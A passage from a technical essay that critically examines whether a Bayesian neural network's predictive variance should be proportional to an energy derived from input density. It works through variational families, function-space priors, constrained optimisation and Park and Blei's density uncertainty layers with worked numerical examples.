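The comparison does work if the noise and the prior variance are the same everywhere and the kernel is translation-invariant. The power laws for Gaussian processes relied on similar assumptions. Under these assumptions, all locations are equivalent in the model before it is fitted to data, so only the arrangement of the training inputs can make one location more uncertain than another. Where data are plentiful, the uncertainty depends mainly on their local density.

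Ju, Nautiyal and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification for Pre-trained VLMs via Riemannian Flow Matching*, try to justify the conclusion for a deep network without those assumptions. They study vision-language models, which turn images and captions into vectors called embeddings. They define epistemic uncertainty as the total variance of an embedding under the posterior, and relate it to density in three steps:

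- For small changes in the weights, the uncertainty is approximately $\mathrm{Tr}(J\Sigma J^\top)$. Here $J$ contains the derivatives of the embedding with respect to the weights, and $\Sigma$ is the posterior covariance of the weights. A large $J$ therefore tends to mean high uncertainty.
- Training drives the average of the loss gradient times $J$ to zero over the training distribution. Ju and colleagues infer that $J$ tends to be small at probable inputs.
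- They assume that the density of the embeddings is proportional to the density of the inputs.

They acknowledge that the second step holds only on average and does not guarantee a small $J$ at each probable input. It can fail badly, as in the earlier example of linear regression without an intercept, where all the training inputs are near 100. The derivative of $wx$ with respect to $w$ is $x$, which is about 100 at the data and zero at the origin. Training still satisfies the condition because positive and negative errors cancel. If a network fits every example perfectly, the loss gradient is zero at each one, so the condition places no limit on $J$.

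The experiments are more encouraging than the derivation. Ju and colleagues fitted a density to the embeddings of a million image-caption pairs and used it to decide which classifications to trust. When they kept only the 10% of ImageNet images with the highest density, accuracy was 73.3%, compared with 71.0% when they selected images by Monte Carlo dropout. On photographs of food, selecting by density gave 90.4%, but selecting by the length of the embedding vector gave 93.4%. On all six test datasets, accuracy almost always rose as they discarded more low-density images.

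The result depended heavily on the density model. With a mixture of Gaussians fitted to the same embeddings, accuracy on a dataset of sketches fell as low-density images were discarded. Even the successful results are averages over many images, so they show that density can help rank predictions by reliability, but not that variance should follow density at each input.

### Three versions of the principle

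The principle can be a claim about rational belief, a default for safety or a screen for unfamiliar inputs. As a claim about belief, it means that anyone whose variance does not fall as density rises is making a mistake. As a default, it means that a modeller who knows little about the function should report more uncertainty where data are sparse. As a screen, it means that low density is a sign that an input is unlike the training data, and it implies nothing about the function.

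| Objection | Rational belief | Safety default | Screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two possible functions | Fails | Survives, since networks are rarely so restricted | Survives |
| Periodic data | Fails | Survives, with needless doubt if the pattern continues | Survives |
| Unequal information per example | Fails | Survives only as a minimum | Survives |
| Rapid change in a dense region | Fails | Survives only as a minimum | Survives, but gives no warning |
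| Rare but easy inputs | Fails | Survives, with needless doubt | Survives, with false alarms |

The claim about belief fails because it leaves out what a person may know about the function. Someone who had excellent evidence that the function is periodic but stayed highly uncertain at input 100 would be ignoring that evidence. If a person has no reason other than the data to distinguish between locations, variance should still fall as density rises where data are plentiful.

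The principle is defensible as a safety default if it sets only a minimum variance. A modeller could require at least a certain variance at improbable inputs and let other evidence raise it anywhere, including in dense regions. The density uncertainty criterion doesn't allow this, because proportionality sets an upper limit as well as a lower one. *LOCUS*, by contrast, uses density only to decide how pessimistic an estimate of the prediction errors to adopt.

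The screen is the easiest version to defend because it needs neither premise 1 nor premise 2. *Role-based Effectiveness of an Epistemic Uncertainty Estimate in Training Models* uses one for laser scans of terrain and describes its score as a density-based proxy, not a Bayesian posterior. The score lies between 0 and 1 on the training data but can exceed 1 on new terrain, which makes unfamiliar shapes stand out. A screen can also take the prediction into account. *GeoFlowVLM* (2026) scores an image together with its predicted class, so a familiar image still gets a high score if such images rarely have that class in the training data. The paper notes that the score measures novelty relative to the data used to fit the density, which may differ from the data used to train the network.

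The distinction also matters for evaluating uncertainty estimates. *Hidden Axis of Uncertainty* treats a stronger dependence between uncertainty and density as a sign of a better model. This is reasonable for a screen, but as a general test of uncertainty it would penalise the periodic model on inputs beyond the training range, even if the pattern continued and its predictions there were accurate.

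However, a screen is no reason to constrain the variance, because the density score can be a separate output or an input to another model. In the terrain study, one classifier receives the score alongside the 17 features that describe each point, and can learn from the labels how much weight to give it.

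## Why a variance constraint at every input is hard to impose

Park and Blei nevertheless build density into the variance itself, by adding their criterion to variational inference. They look for the distribution $q$ that solves

$$\max_{q\in\mathcal Q}\;\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log p(y_i\mid x_i,\theta)\big]-\mathrm{KL}\big(q(\theta)\,\|\,p(\theta)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathrm{Var}_{q}[f(x;\theta)]\propto E(x)\ \text{for all }x .$$

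The objective is the usual ELBO, and $\mathcal Q$ is the variational family. Without the constraint, the solution depends only on the training examples, the prior and $\mathcal Q$. The constraint adds one condition for every possible input, including inputs far from any training example.

Linear regression has a closed-form solution. If the weights have covariance $S$, the variance at $x$ is $x^\top S x$, and the Gaussian energy is $\tfrac12x^\top\Sigma^{-1}x$. These are proportional at every $x$ only if the two matrices are proportional, so a Gaussian $q$ that satisfies the constraint must have the form

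$$q(w)=\mathcal N(\mu,\gamma\Sigma^{-1}).$$

The exact posterior has this form, with $\gamma=1/(\beta N)$, so maximising the ELBO under the constraint still recovers it. The infinitely many conditions, one for each input, reduce to one matrix equation because both sides are quadratic in $x$. This reduction does not carry over to neural networks.

### Models that cannot satisfy the constraint

Suppose the training inputs form clusters at $-3$ and $3$, and the energy model is an equal mixture of two Gaussians with those centres and variance 1. If we set the additive constant so that the lowest energy is 0, the energy is 0 at each cluster's centre, 3.8 at input 0 and 4.5 at input 6.

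A model that is linear in some features $\phi(x)$, with weight covariance $S$, has variance $\phi(x)^\top S\,\phi(x)$. For a straight line $a+bx$ the features are 1 and $x$, which gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(a)+2\,\mathrm{Cov}(a,b)\,x+\mathrm{Var}(b)\,x^2 .$$

The coefficient of $x^2$ can't be negative, so the variance is a convex function of $x$, and its value at 0 is at most the average of its values at $-3$ and $3$. The energy requires a higher variance at 0 than at either cluster, which no distribution over straight lines can provide. Adding a constant to the energy doesn't help, because it raises all three required values equally.

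Adding the feature $x^2$ lets the variance peak in the gap, as in the earlier example with an uncertain curvature coefficient. But the variance is then a polynomial, so it can't be proportional to the mixture's energy, which isn't one. In that example, the variance rises 24-fold between inputs 6 and 12, while the energy rises ninefold. More features can improve the match over a bounded range, but the variance can be exactly proportional to the energy only if the energy is a combination of products of the features.

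One simple way to make the variance exactly $\gamma E(x)$ at every input, for any energy $E$, is to use $\sqrt{E(x)}$ as a feature, give it an independent random weight with mean zero and variance $\gamma$, and keep all the other weights fixed.

### Independent weights and dropout

A neural network learns its features, so it is much more flexible than a straight line, but the variational family can remove that flexibility. *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* proves two limits for ReLU networks with one hidden layer and any number of hidden units.

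- **Independent Gaussian weights.** Take two inputs $p$ and $q$ on opposite sides of the origin, on a line through it. At any point $r$ between them that is closer to the origin than both, $\mathrm{Var}[f(r)]\le\mathrm{Var}[f(p)]+\mathrm{Var}[f(q)]$. The same bound holds for a line that crosses one of the planes $x_d=0$ at a right angle, if $r$ is closer to that plane than $p$ and $q$ are.
- **Monte Carlo dropout.** If dropout leaves the inputs themselves alone, the variance is a convex function of $x$.

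The proof starts by holding the first-layer weights fixed. Let $h_i(x)$ be the output of hidden unit $i$, let $w_i$ be its output weight, and let $b$ be the output bias. Because the output weights are independent, the variance is

$$\sum_i\mathrm{Var}(w_i)\,h_i(x)^2+\mathrm{Var}(b).$$

Each $h_i$ is zero up to some boundary and then rises linearly, so its square is convex, and so is the sum. Correlated weights would add terms $2\,\mathrm{Cov}(w_i,w_j)\,h_i(x)h_j(x)$, which can be negative and so could make the variance small at the data and larger in between. With dropout, the first-layer weights are fixed, so the sum is the whole variance. With independent Gaussian weights, uncertainty in the first layer adds a second term, which need not be convex but is restricted enough for the bound to hold.

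For an infinitely wide ReLU network with one hidden layer and data clustered at $-3$ and $3$, the exact epistemic variance was 0.63 at 0 and 0.10 at each cluster. If the weights are independent and the variance at the clusters is the same, the variance at 0 can be at most 0.20.

The density uncertainty criterion is subject to the same limits. Dropout can't satisfy it for the two-Gaussian energy, for the same reason as with the straight line. For independent Gaussian weights, whether they can satisfy it depends on the arbitrary additive constant in the energy. If the energy is $c$ at the clusters and $c+3.8$ at 0, the bound requires $c+3.8\le 2c$, so $c$ must be at least 3.8. Adding a large enough constant therefore removes this particular obstacle, but the energy in the gap can then be at most twice the energy at the clusters.

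These limits hold for every distribution in each family, so a better optimiser or prior would not remove them. To check this, the researchers trained networks with 50 hidden units to match a target variance that peaked in the middle, instead of optimising the ELBO. Both families gave too little variance near the origin and too much further out, and the dropout variance was almost flat.

### Deeper networks

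In principle, a second hidden layer removes these limits. The same paper proves that, if the network is wide enough, both families can approximate any continuous mean function and any continuous non-negative variance function as closely as desired on any closed, bounded set of inputs.

For Gaussian weights, the construction uses the same technique as the $\sqrt{E(x)}$ feature. Let $g$ be the target mean and $h$ the target variance. The second hidden layer has two units, and all the weights before it have almost no variance. One unit computes $g(x)$ plus a constant that keeps it from going negative, which a bias later subtracts. This unit's output weight also has almost no variance. The other unit computes $\sqrt{h(x)}$ and has an output weight with mean 0 and variance 1, so it adds variance $h(x)$ without changing the mean.

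A two-layer network can therefore come close to the criterion over a bounded region. The same absolute error bound holds across the region, so the ratio of variance to energy can still be badly wrong where the energy is close to zero. The theorem fails if dropout applies to the inputs, because two inputs with very different mean predictions then can't both have small variance.

Training may not find such a distribution. The researchers used two clusters of inputs in the plane and compared each method's standard deviation with that of exact inference in the infinitely wide network, at 300 points on a line through both clusters. Variational inference with independent weights and Monte Carlo dropout were often overconfident by a factor of about ten between the clusters, and somewhat underconfident at the clusters. Extra layers didn't help. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo agreed closely with the exact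 calculation for networks with one and two hidden layers, the only depths tested.

They then fitted the variational distribution directly to a reference mean and variance with high uncertainty in the gap, and maximised the ELBO from there. The uncertainty in the gap disappeared again. This is the best evidence in favour of a constraint, because the family contained a distribution with the desired variance and the standard objective led away from it. It also means that imposing the constraint would lower the ELBO. In current work, *Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution* still lists missing uncertainty between clusters as a frequent fault of variational networks.

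The fault causes practical problems when a model chooses its own training data. In another experiment, the researchers started with five examples from a dataset of 11,934, with 14 input variables, and repeatedly added the example with the highest predictive variance. They compared the test error after 50 of these additions with the error after adding 50 random examples. The outcomes have a standard deviation of 1, so a model that always predicts the mean has an error of about 1.

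| Method | 1 hidden layer, chosen | 1 hidden layer, random | 4 hidden layers, chosen | 4 hidden layers, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact inference, infinite width | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Independent Gaussian weights | 0.94 | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.47 |

With independent weights and one hidden layer, choosing examples by variance was much worse than choosing them at random. It took too many examples from clusters far from the origin and none from the nearest clusters, which lie roughly between the others. With four layers, it was no worse than random choice but hardly any better.

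### Computing the variance

The variance of a deep network's output generally has no closed form. Estimating it at one input requires drawing weights from $q$, running the network for each draw and taking the variance of the outputs. If the outputs are roughly Gaussian, the estimate's typical relative error with $M$ draws is $\sqrt{2/(M-1)}$. With 25 draws, the number Park and Blei use for their classification tests, the error is 29%. Reducing it to 1% would require about 20,000 draws. Gradient-based training can tolerate noisy estimates, but nobody can use them to confirm an exact proportionality, even at a single input.

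Approximations that give the variance a closed form change the model. Cinquin and Bamler (2024), in *Well-Defined Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks via Regularized KL-Divergence*, treat the network as linear in its weights near their mean, as the linearised Laplace approximation does. A constraint on the resulting formula controls the variance of the linearised model, which can differ from that of the original network. Keeping only the last layer's weights uncertain makes the formula exact, but the learned features again limit which variance functions are possible.

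There are also far more conditions than parameters. A network with one input and one layer of 50 hidden units has 151 weights and biases, so an independent Gaussian over each gives 302 means and variances to adjust. Exact proportionality at 1,000 inputs requires solving 1,000 equations, and in general no choice of those 302 numbers and a scale $\gamma$ solves them all. Allowing a tolerance is more realistic, but we would still have to check that the variance stays within it everywhere. With 14 input variables, even a grid of ten values per variable has $10^{14}$ points to check.

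### Where the training data are silent

Ordinary training examples don't help find violations in regions without data, which are the regions the constraint is for. *Everywhere Learning* (Boero, Hounie and colleagues, 2026) studies how to train models under pointwise constraints that must hold with probability one under a data distribution. If that distribution is uniform over $[-4,-2]$ and $[2,4]$, the whole gap between them has probability zero, so a model could have zero variance at input 0 and still satisfy the constraint in this sense. Regions with little data pose a similar problem. If a region contains one in 10,000 inputs, a training set of 10,000 has a 37% chance of missing it completely.

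Unlike most requirements on a model, a variance constraint can be tested without outcomes, by picking an input in the gap and comparing the variance there with the energy. But it is hard to decide which inputs to pick and to know what the energy should be there. In the two-cluster example, the mixture of Gaussians gives an energy about 3.8 higher at 0 than at the clusters. A mixture of two Cauchy distributions with the same centres and a scale of 1, which has heavier tails, gives a difference of only 1.6. Because there is no data near 0, the choice between these values depends on the assumed shape of the density.

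D'Angelo and Henning argue that in high dimensions no test can cover the space of unfamiliar inputs, since it contains everything except the familiar ones. They suggest instead treating the uncertainty as an energy and drawing samples from the corresponding density. If the variance were exactly $\gamma E(x)$, the density proportional to $e^{-\mathrm{Var}[f(x)]/\gamma}$ would be the fitted input density, so the samples should resemble the training inputs. Samples that don't resemble them show where the variance is too low. Bayesian neural networks can fail this test. In two-dimensional slices of the space of digit images, D'Angelo and Henning found that the points where an infinitely wide ReLU network had the lowest variance were not necessarily images like those in the training data. The test is worse at finding places where the variance is too high, and sampling is difficult in many dimensions.

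### Penalties at sampled inputs

A more modest approach is to penalise low uncertainty at a sample of inputs outside the data. Hafner, Tran and colleagues (2018), in *Noise Contrastive Priors for Functional Uncertainty*, note that a uniform distribution over everything outside the training data is ill-defined, because the space is infinite. They add random noise to the training inputs instead. In their Bayesian network only the output layer has uncertain weights, and the loss is

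$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log p(y\mid x,\theta)\big]+\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathcal N(\mu,\sigma^2)\,\|\,q(f(\tilde x))\big),$$

where $\tilde x$ is a noisy copy of $x$ and $\mathcal N(\mu,\sigma^2)$ is a deliberately wide distribution, usually centred on the original outcome. The second term replaces the usual divergence between weights. Like the negative log-likelihood, it penalises a variance that is too small much more than one that is too large by the same factor, so it mainly punishes overconfidence.

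The target variance is the same at every noisy input, whatever its density. Replacing $\sigma^2$ with $\gamma E(\tilde x)$ would turn the loss into a soft version of the density uncertainty criterion. The model could still violate the criterion wherever a better fit outweighed the penalty.

The noise also reaches only a little way beyond the data. If the inputs are uniform on $[-4,-2]$ and $[2,4]$ and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, about 80% of the noisy inputs stay in their original interval, and only about one in 10,000 lands within 0.5 of the origin. Hafner and colleagues hypothesise that high uncertainty near the edge of the data will spread to the rest of the space. Their one-dimensional experiment is consistent with this. The training data came from two bands, and the penalty prevented the overconfidence that an ordinary variational network showed outside them. But the loss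 doesn't guarantee this spread, which depends on how the network extrapolates and is easiest to achieve with a single input dimension.

### Priors on functions

Function-space variational inference takes a different route. It replaces the prior on weights by a prior on functions, often a Gaussian process, and maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}\big[\log p(Y\mid X,f)\big]-\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P),$$

where $P$ is the prior over functions and $Q$ is the distribution over functions that the network's random weights produce. With a short-range RBF kernel, exact inference gives low variance near data and high variance elsewhere. A network that came close to this posterior would have roughly the behavior that Park and Blei want, although its variance would not be proportional to an energy.

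The divergence takes every input into account. Burt, Ober and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Variational Inference in Function-Space*, start from an earlier result that it equals

$$\sup_{A}\;\mathrm{KL}(Q_A\,\|\,P_A),$$

the largest divergence between the function values at any finite set of inputs $A$. They then prove that it is infinite for practically every ordinary network if the prior is a Gaussian process with infinitely many basis functions.

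The divergence is infinite whenever $Q$ gives positive probability to an event that has probability zero under $P$. For example, if $Q$ is a distribution over straight lines, the value at input 2 is always the average of the values at 1 and 3, which has probability zero under a Gaussian process with an RBF kernel. A network with finitely many weights has the same problem once $A$ contains more inputs than the network has weights. The divergence is also infinite when the prior and the approximation are both ReLU networks with one hidden layer but have different widths.

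When the prior comes from the same network as $Q$, the divergence is finite and no larger than the divergence between the weight distributions. But a prior on the weights still determines that prior, so it can't supply properties that the network's own prior lacks. *Approximating Measures on Function Spaces* (2026) repeats the general condition that the divergence remains finite only if the variational family is compatible with the prior.

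When the divergence is infinite, the objective can't be used to distinguish good approximations from bad ones. As Burt and colleagues point out, this doesn't mean that networks approximate Gaussian processes badly. One repair is to average the divergence over random finite sets $A$ instead of taking the largest value. Burt and colleagues tried this on linear regression problems, where they could compute the exact posterior. Drawing new inputs at every step worked better than keeping one set fixed, but every sampled version overfitted to some degree, because an average understates the largest value.

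Cinquin and Bamler make the divergence finite by adding a small constant $\delta$ to the variance of both distributions in every direction. If the prior has variance 1 in some direction and the network has none, the cost is

$$\tfrac12\left(\ln\frac{1+\delta}{\delta}-\frac{1}{1+\delta}\right),$$

which is about 11 for their setting of $\delta=10^{-10}$. The mismatch is still expensive, but a program can now compare one network with another. On synthetic data their method came closer to the exact Gaussian-process posterior than the other Bayesian networks did. The architecture still mattered, though. With rough priors, the uncertainty of small ReLU networks collapsed.

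The repaired objective also doesn't specify which region to use. A program has to estimate the divergence at selected inputs, called measurement points. For images, Cinquin and Bamler compared measurement points drawn from random noise with ones drawn from KMNIST, a collection of handwritten Japanese characters. The table gives results for their method.

| Training images | Measurement points | Accuracy at detecting unfamiliar images | Expected calibration error |
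|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Random | 92.1% | 0.002 |
| Handwritten digits | KMNIST | 98.0% | 0.006 |
| Clothing | Random | 85.3% | 0.020 |
| Clothing | KMNIST | 99.7% | 0.042 |

Better measurement points greatly improved detection but roughly doubled or tripled the calibration error on familiar images. Because the result depends on which points are chosen, it reflects a prior guess about which unfamiliar inputs matter. This is a serious limitation for a constraint meant to hold at every input.

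D'Angelo and Henning point out that methods for making a network's weight prior imitate a Gaussian process also depend on a chosen region, although they don't present this as a flaw. They show samples from a network of width 3,000 whose weight prior had been matched to a Gaussian process within a chosen interval, and the match applies only inside that interval. They argue that choosing the interval in advance is conceptually close to training on out-of-distribution data.

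More recent work improves the match but still requires that choice. In *Hi-fi functional priors by learning activations*, Sendera, Sorkhei and Kuśmierczyk (2025) use trainable activation functions and find that a single wide hidden layer can then reproduce complicated function priors. *Near-Optimal Approximations for Bayesian Inference in Function Space* (2025) drops the parametric family and runs gradient descent directly on distributions over functions. This avoids the incompatibility, but the result is no longer a distribution over a network's weights.

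### Changing the posterior by its expectations

Posterior regularisation keeps the weight prior and adds a penalty to the ELBO when $q$ lacks some desired property. *Function-Space Priors for Bayesian Neural ODEs with Application to Vessel Trajectory Prediction* (2026) uses a penalty of this kind, in a model that predicts the paths of ships. It subtracts $\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_q[R(\theta)]$, where $R(\theta)$ measures how poorly the function with weights $\theta$ fits a Gaussian-process prior at a finite set of inputs. The result is an ordinary ELBO with the modified prior

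$$\tilde p(\theta)\propto p(\theta)\,e^{-\lambda R(\theta)},$$

and the paper notes that this avoids the infinite divergence.

A constraint on variance doesn't fit this scheme, because variance is a property of the distribution $q$ over functions. Each function has only one value at each input, so a penalty on individual functions can't measure how much the functions in $q$ disagree.

If the mean prediction $m(x)$ is fixed in advance, the variance becomes an ordinary expectation, $\mathbb{E}_q[(f(x)-m(x))^2]$, and the method works formally. With a multiplier $\lambda_j$ for each constrained input $x_j$, and no restriction on the family, the solution is

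$$q(\theta)\propto p(\theta\mid D)\,\exp\Big(-\sum_j\lambda_j\big(f(x_j;\theta)-m(x_j)\big)^2\Big).$$

A positive multiplier acts like an invented observation of $m(x_j)$ with noise variance $1/(2\lambda_j)$, so it lowers the variance. The criterion requires a higher variance in gaps between training inputs, and only a negative multiplier can raise it, which amounts to removing observations.

A straight line fitted to ten inputs at $-3$ and ten at $3$, with noise variance 1, has variance 0.05 at 0 and 0.10 at the clusters. Raising the variance at 0 to 0.86 removes 19 observations' worth of information about the value there. It also raises the variance at the clusters to 0.91 and lowers the ELBO by about 6.7. The model is now much less certain where it has data, and its variance is still lower in the gap than at the clusters. The multiplier can force the variance up at one input, but it can't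 add functions to a model that contains only straight lines.

### A multiplier for every input

Semi-infinite programming covers problems with finitely many variables and infinitely many constraints. A standard method imposes the constraint at a finite set of inputs, solves that problem, searches for the input with the worst violation, adds it to the set and repeats. For a neural network, the search is itself a hard optimisation problem. The variance and the energy can both have many local maxima and minima, so a search that stops at a local maximum of the violation doesn't rule out larger violations elsewhere.

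Boero and colleagues instead use a multiplier $\lambda(x)$ for every data point and learn the multipliers along with the model. Points where the constraint is hard to satisfy get larger multipliers and so more weight in training. At the optimum,

$$\lambda^*(x)=\frac{\text{sensitivity of the optimum to the constraint at }x}{\text{probability density of }x}.$$

A large multiplier therefore marks an input that matters a lot but rarely occurs in a sample. Boero and colleagues prove learning guarantees if the multipliers are bounded, and give an example of what can go wrong otherwise. The task is to choose the largest number $\theta$ that never exceeds a random $x$ between 0 and 1. The correct answer is 0, but a learner that sees only a sample will choose the smallest value in the sample. The table gives the median error for two distributions of $x$.

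| Sample size | $x$ uniform | $x$ very rarely near 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0007 | 0.12 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0000007 | 0.066 |

In the last column, the probability that $x$ is below a value $t$ is $e^{1-1/t}$. A thousand times as much data reduces the error by less than half. The density uncertainty criterion is strictest where data are rarest, so it can have the same problem.

Boero and colleagues' remedy is to cap the multipliers. They prove that this is equivalent to letting the model violate the constraints but penalizing the violations, which tends to concentrate them on a small set of points. In their experiments, a network predicted whether a team of AI agents would solve a coding problem, and one of the two sources of problems had considerably fewer training examples. With capped multipliers, accuracy rose by 10.0% on the smaller source and fell by 0.7% on the larger one. However,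 even the smaller source had training examples. For the density criterion, a cap would tend to relax the constraint at rare inputs to which the solution is sensitive, such as those in a gap, which are the inputs the constraint is supposed to protect.

A variance constraint involves no outcomes, so an analyst could draw as many inputs as needed uniformly from a box that includes the gap, rather than from the training distribution. This removes the shortage of samples in low dimensions, but the analyst again has to choose the region. For neural networks, the guarantees also include an error term that more data do not reduce, and they ensure the constraint holds only for most inputs drawn from the chosen distribution.

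### Building the constraint into the model

The remaining option is to design a model that can't violate the constraint. *Constrained Neural Parameterization for Optimization in Function Spaces* (2026) does this for several kinds of pointwise constraint on a function's values. According to the paper, a flexible class of functions with a constraint built in may no longer be able to approximate some functions that satisfy the constraint.

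The $\sqrt{E(x)}$ feature does the same for variance. The model is

$$f(x)=m(x)+\varepsilon\sqrt{E(x)},\qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,\gamma),$$

and it satisfies the criterion at every input, with no sampling and no multipliers. But all its uncertainty comes from one random number. An accurate measurement at input 6, where the energy is 4.5, would determine $\varepsilon$ and remove the uncertainty at 0 as well, six units away. Under a Gaussian process with an RBF kernel of length scale 1, the same measurement would tell us almost nothing about the value at 0. The criterion fixes the variance at each input but leaves open how errors at different inputs are related, and that relation determines what the model can learn from new data. Park and Blei use this device inside each layer of a network, with separate random numbers for each hidden unit.

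## Density uncertainty layers, which impose the constraint layer by layer

In a residual network, each layer adds a correction to the values it receives instead of replacing them. Park and Blei start from a network of this kind and give each linear layer $f_\ell$ its own energy model $E_\ell$. An initial layer computes $a_1$ from the input $x$, and each later step is

$$h_\ell=\pi(a_\ell),\qquad a_{\ell+1}=a_\ell+f_\ell(h_\ell),$$

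where $\pi$ is an activation function such as ReLU. The constraint now applies to one layer at a time. For every possible $h_\ell$, the variance that the layer's own noise adds to each of its outputs must be proportional to $E_\ell(h_\ell)$. Park and Blei describe the resulting layer as satisfying the density uncertainty criterion by design. That is true of a single layer whose input is held fixed, but it doesn't follow for the whole network.

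### One layer by hand

The $j$-th output of a density uncertainty layer is

$$f^j(h)=w^j\cdot h+\varepsilon^j\sqrt{E(h)}+\eta^j,\qquad E(h)=\tfrac12h^\top\Sigma^{-1}h .$$

The weights $w^j$ are deterministic. The noise terms $\varepsilon^j$ and $\eta^j$ are independent Gaussians with mean zero and variances $\gamma^j$ and $\beta^j$, so the output has variance $\gamma^jE(h)+\beta^j$. Training adjusts $\gamma^j$ and $\beta^j$ separately for each output, but all outputs of a layer share the same energy $E(h)$.

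Take a layer that receives two hidden units. Suppose they usually rise and fall together, and the Gaussian fitted to them has

$$\Sigma=\begin{pmatrix}1.25&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Sigma^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}4&-4\\-4&5\end{pmatrix},\qquad E(h)=2(h_1-h_2)^2+\tfrac12h_2^2 .$$

Let one output have weights $(0.5,0.5)$, with $\gamma=0.1$ and $\beta=0.05$.

| Hidden units $h$ | Mean output | Energy | Variance | Standard deviation |
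|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(1,1)$, typical | 1 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| $(2,0)$, unusual | 1 | 8 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| $(0,0)$, both off | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.22 |

The layer makes the same mean prediction for the first two inputs but is much less certain about the second, because one unit is strongly active while the unit that is usually active with it is off. The third row shows a weakness. Because the Gaussian has mean zero, its energy is lowest when every unit is off, even if no training input turns them all off.

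### Noise in the output instead of the weights

A Bayesian layer normally has random weights. If their covariance were $\tfrac12\gamma\Sigma^{-1}$, the output would have exactly the variance $\gamma E(h)$, but a program would have to draw a full set of weights for every output. Park and Blei instead add the noise directly to the output, which requires only two random numbers per output and makes the gradients less noisy. They call the objective reparametrised because the weights are deterministic and all the randomness comes from outside variables.

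The two versions have the same distribution of outputs for any single input, but they differ in how errors at different inputs are correlated. With random weights, the errors at $(1,1)$ and $(2,0)$ are uncorrelated, because $(1,1)\,\Sigma^{-1}(2,0)^\top=0$. If the same $\varepsilon$ is used for both inputs, their density-dependent errors are perfectly correlated. Drawing a new $\varepsilon$ for each input makes these errors uncorrelated for every pair of inputs, even nearly identical ones.

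The change also affects how much uncertainty the ELBO will choose. Consider a single density uncertainty layer used for linear regression, with $d$ input variables, $N$ examples, noise variance $\sigma^2$ and a very wide prior on $\varepsilon$. The average energy of the training inputs is $d/2$, so the part of the ELBO that depends on $\gamma$ is

$$-\frac{\gamma}{2\sigma^2}\cdot\frac{Nd}{2}+\frac12\ln\gamma ,$$

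which is largest at $\gamma=2\sigma^2/(Nd)$. Exact Bayesian regression has $\gamma=2\sigma^2/N$, which is $d$ times as large. With 50 input variables, 1,000 examples and noise variance 1, the exact epistemic variance averages 0.05 over the training inputs. The layer's averages 0.002, half of it from $\eta$. The ELBO rewards random weights for staying spread out in $d$ directions, but it rewards $\varepsilon$ for staying spread out in only one.

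With random weights, the constrained posterior for linear regression was the exact posterior. The layer preserves the shape of the variance, but it preserves the scale only when there is a single input variable. The criterion does not fix the scale.

### The energy model and its cost

Computing $E(h)$ directly would mean inverting $\Sigma$. Park and Blei avoid this by learning the inverse in the form $\Sigma^{-1}=LDL^\top$. Here $L$ is lower triangular with ones on its diagonal, and $D$ is a diagonal matrix with no negative entries. The energy is then half of a sum of squares,

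$$E(h)=\tfrac12\big\|D^{1/2}L^\top h\big\|^2 .$$

In the two-unit example, $L^\top h=(h_1-h_2,\;h_2)$ and $D$ has entries 4 and 1. The first entry of $L^\top h$ is the error in predicting unit 1 from unit 2. $D$ multiplies the square of this error by 4, which is the same as dividing it by the usual squared error, 0.25. In a wider layer, each entry of $L^\top h$ is likewise the error in predicting one unit from those after it.

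This form also simplifies the normalising constant of the Gaussian, since $\log|\Sigma|=-\sum_j\log D_{jj}$. That term is needed to fit the density, because without it, setting $D$ to zero would minimise every energy.

For a layer of width $d$, the main extra computation is the product $L^\top h$, which takes $O(d^2)$ operations, the same order as an ordinary linear layer. The layer computes this product once and uses it for all the outputs.

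Convolutional layers, which process images by applying the same small filter at every position, need a different method. A 32 × 32 grid with 16 values at each position has 16,384 features, and a full $\Sigma^{-1}$ for them would have 134 million distinct entries. Park and Blei replace the product $L^\top h$ with a masked convolution. The filter predicts each feature from its neighbours, and a mask blocks the neighbours on one side of a fixed ordering, which keeps the equivalent matrix $L$ triangular. A 3 × 3 filter for this grid has at most 2,304 weights. However, each prediction can use only features within the filter's reach.

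For linear layers there is a cheaper alternative, a mixture of $K$ Gaussians whose covariances have the form $\Sigma=vv^\top+D$, with $v$ a vector and $D$ again diagonal. Each inverse has a closed form,

$$\Sigma^{-1}=D^{-1}-\frac{D^{-1}vv^\top D^{-1}}{1+v^\top D^{-1}v},$$

so one component takes $O(d)$ operations and the mixture takes $O(Kd)$. Park and Blei consider one such component too restrictive, but report a negligible loss of performance with $K$ as low as about 1% of the width. For a layer of 1,000 units, ten components need 20,000 numbers for their vectors and diagonals, compared with about 500,000 for the $LDL^\top$ form. A mixture's negative log density can be negative, so it needs an added constant before the layer can take its square root.

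### Training two objectives together

Training has to fit both the predictions and the energies. The first objective is the ELBO, with the noise variables in place of random weights. It fits $\phi$, which stands for the weights and the noise variances. (The published formula adds the divergence instead of subtracting it, presumably a misprint.) The second objective fits the energy parameters $\omega$ to the hidden features:

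$$\mathcal L_\omega=\sum_{i=1}^N\sum_\ell\mathbb E_q\big[\log p_{\text{energy}}(h_\ell;\omega_\ell)\big]+\log p(\omega_\ell).$$

The expectation is over the noise in earlier layers, so that noise becomes part of the density that later layers model.

In the first objective, the likelihood favours less noise and the divergence favours more. If the prior variance is $s^2$, each $\varepsilon$ contributes

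$$\tfrac12\left(\frac{\gamma}{s^2}-1-\ln\frac{\gamma}{s^2}\right)$$

to the divergence. This is zero at $\gamma=s^2$ and infinite at $\gamma=0$, so training can make the noise very small but can't remove it. Park and Blei set $s=1$ after trying 0.1, 1 and 10 on held-out images. They started the posterior standard deviations at a value such as 0.001 for image classification, to keep training stable. In their regression benchmarks they used 0.1 because smaller starting values led to overfitting. The amount of uncertainty in a trained network therefore depends partly on where training started.

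The two objectives also share quantities, which creates two risks.

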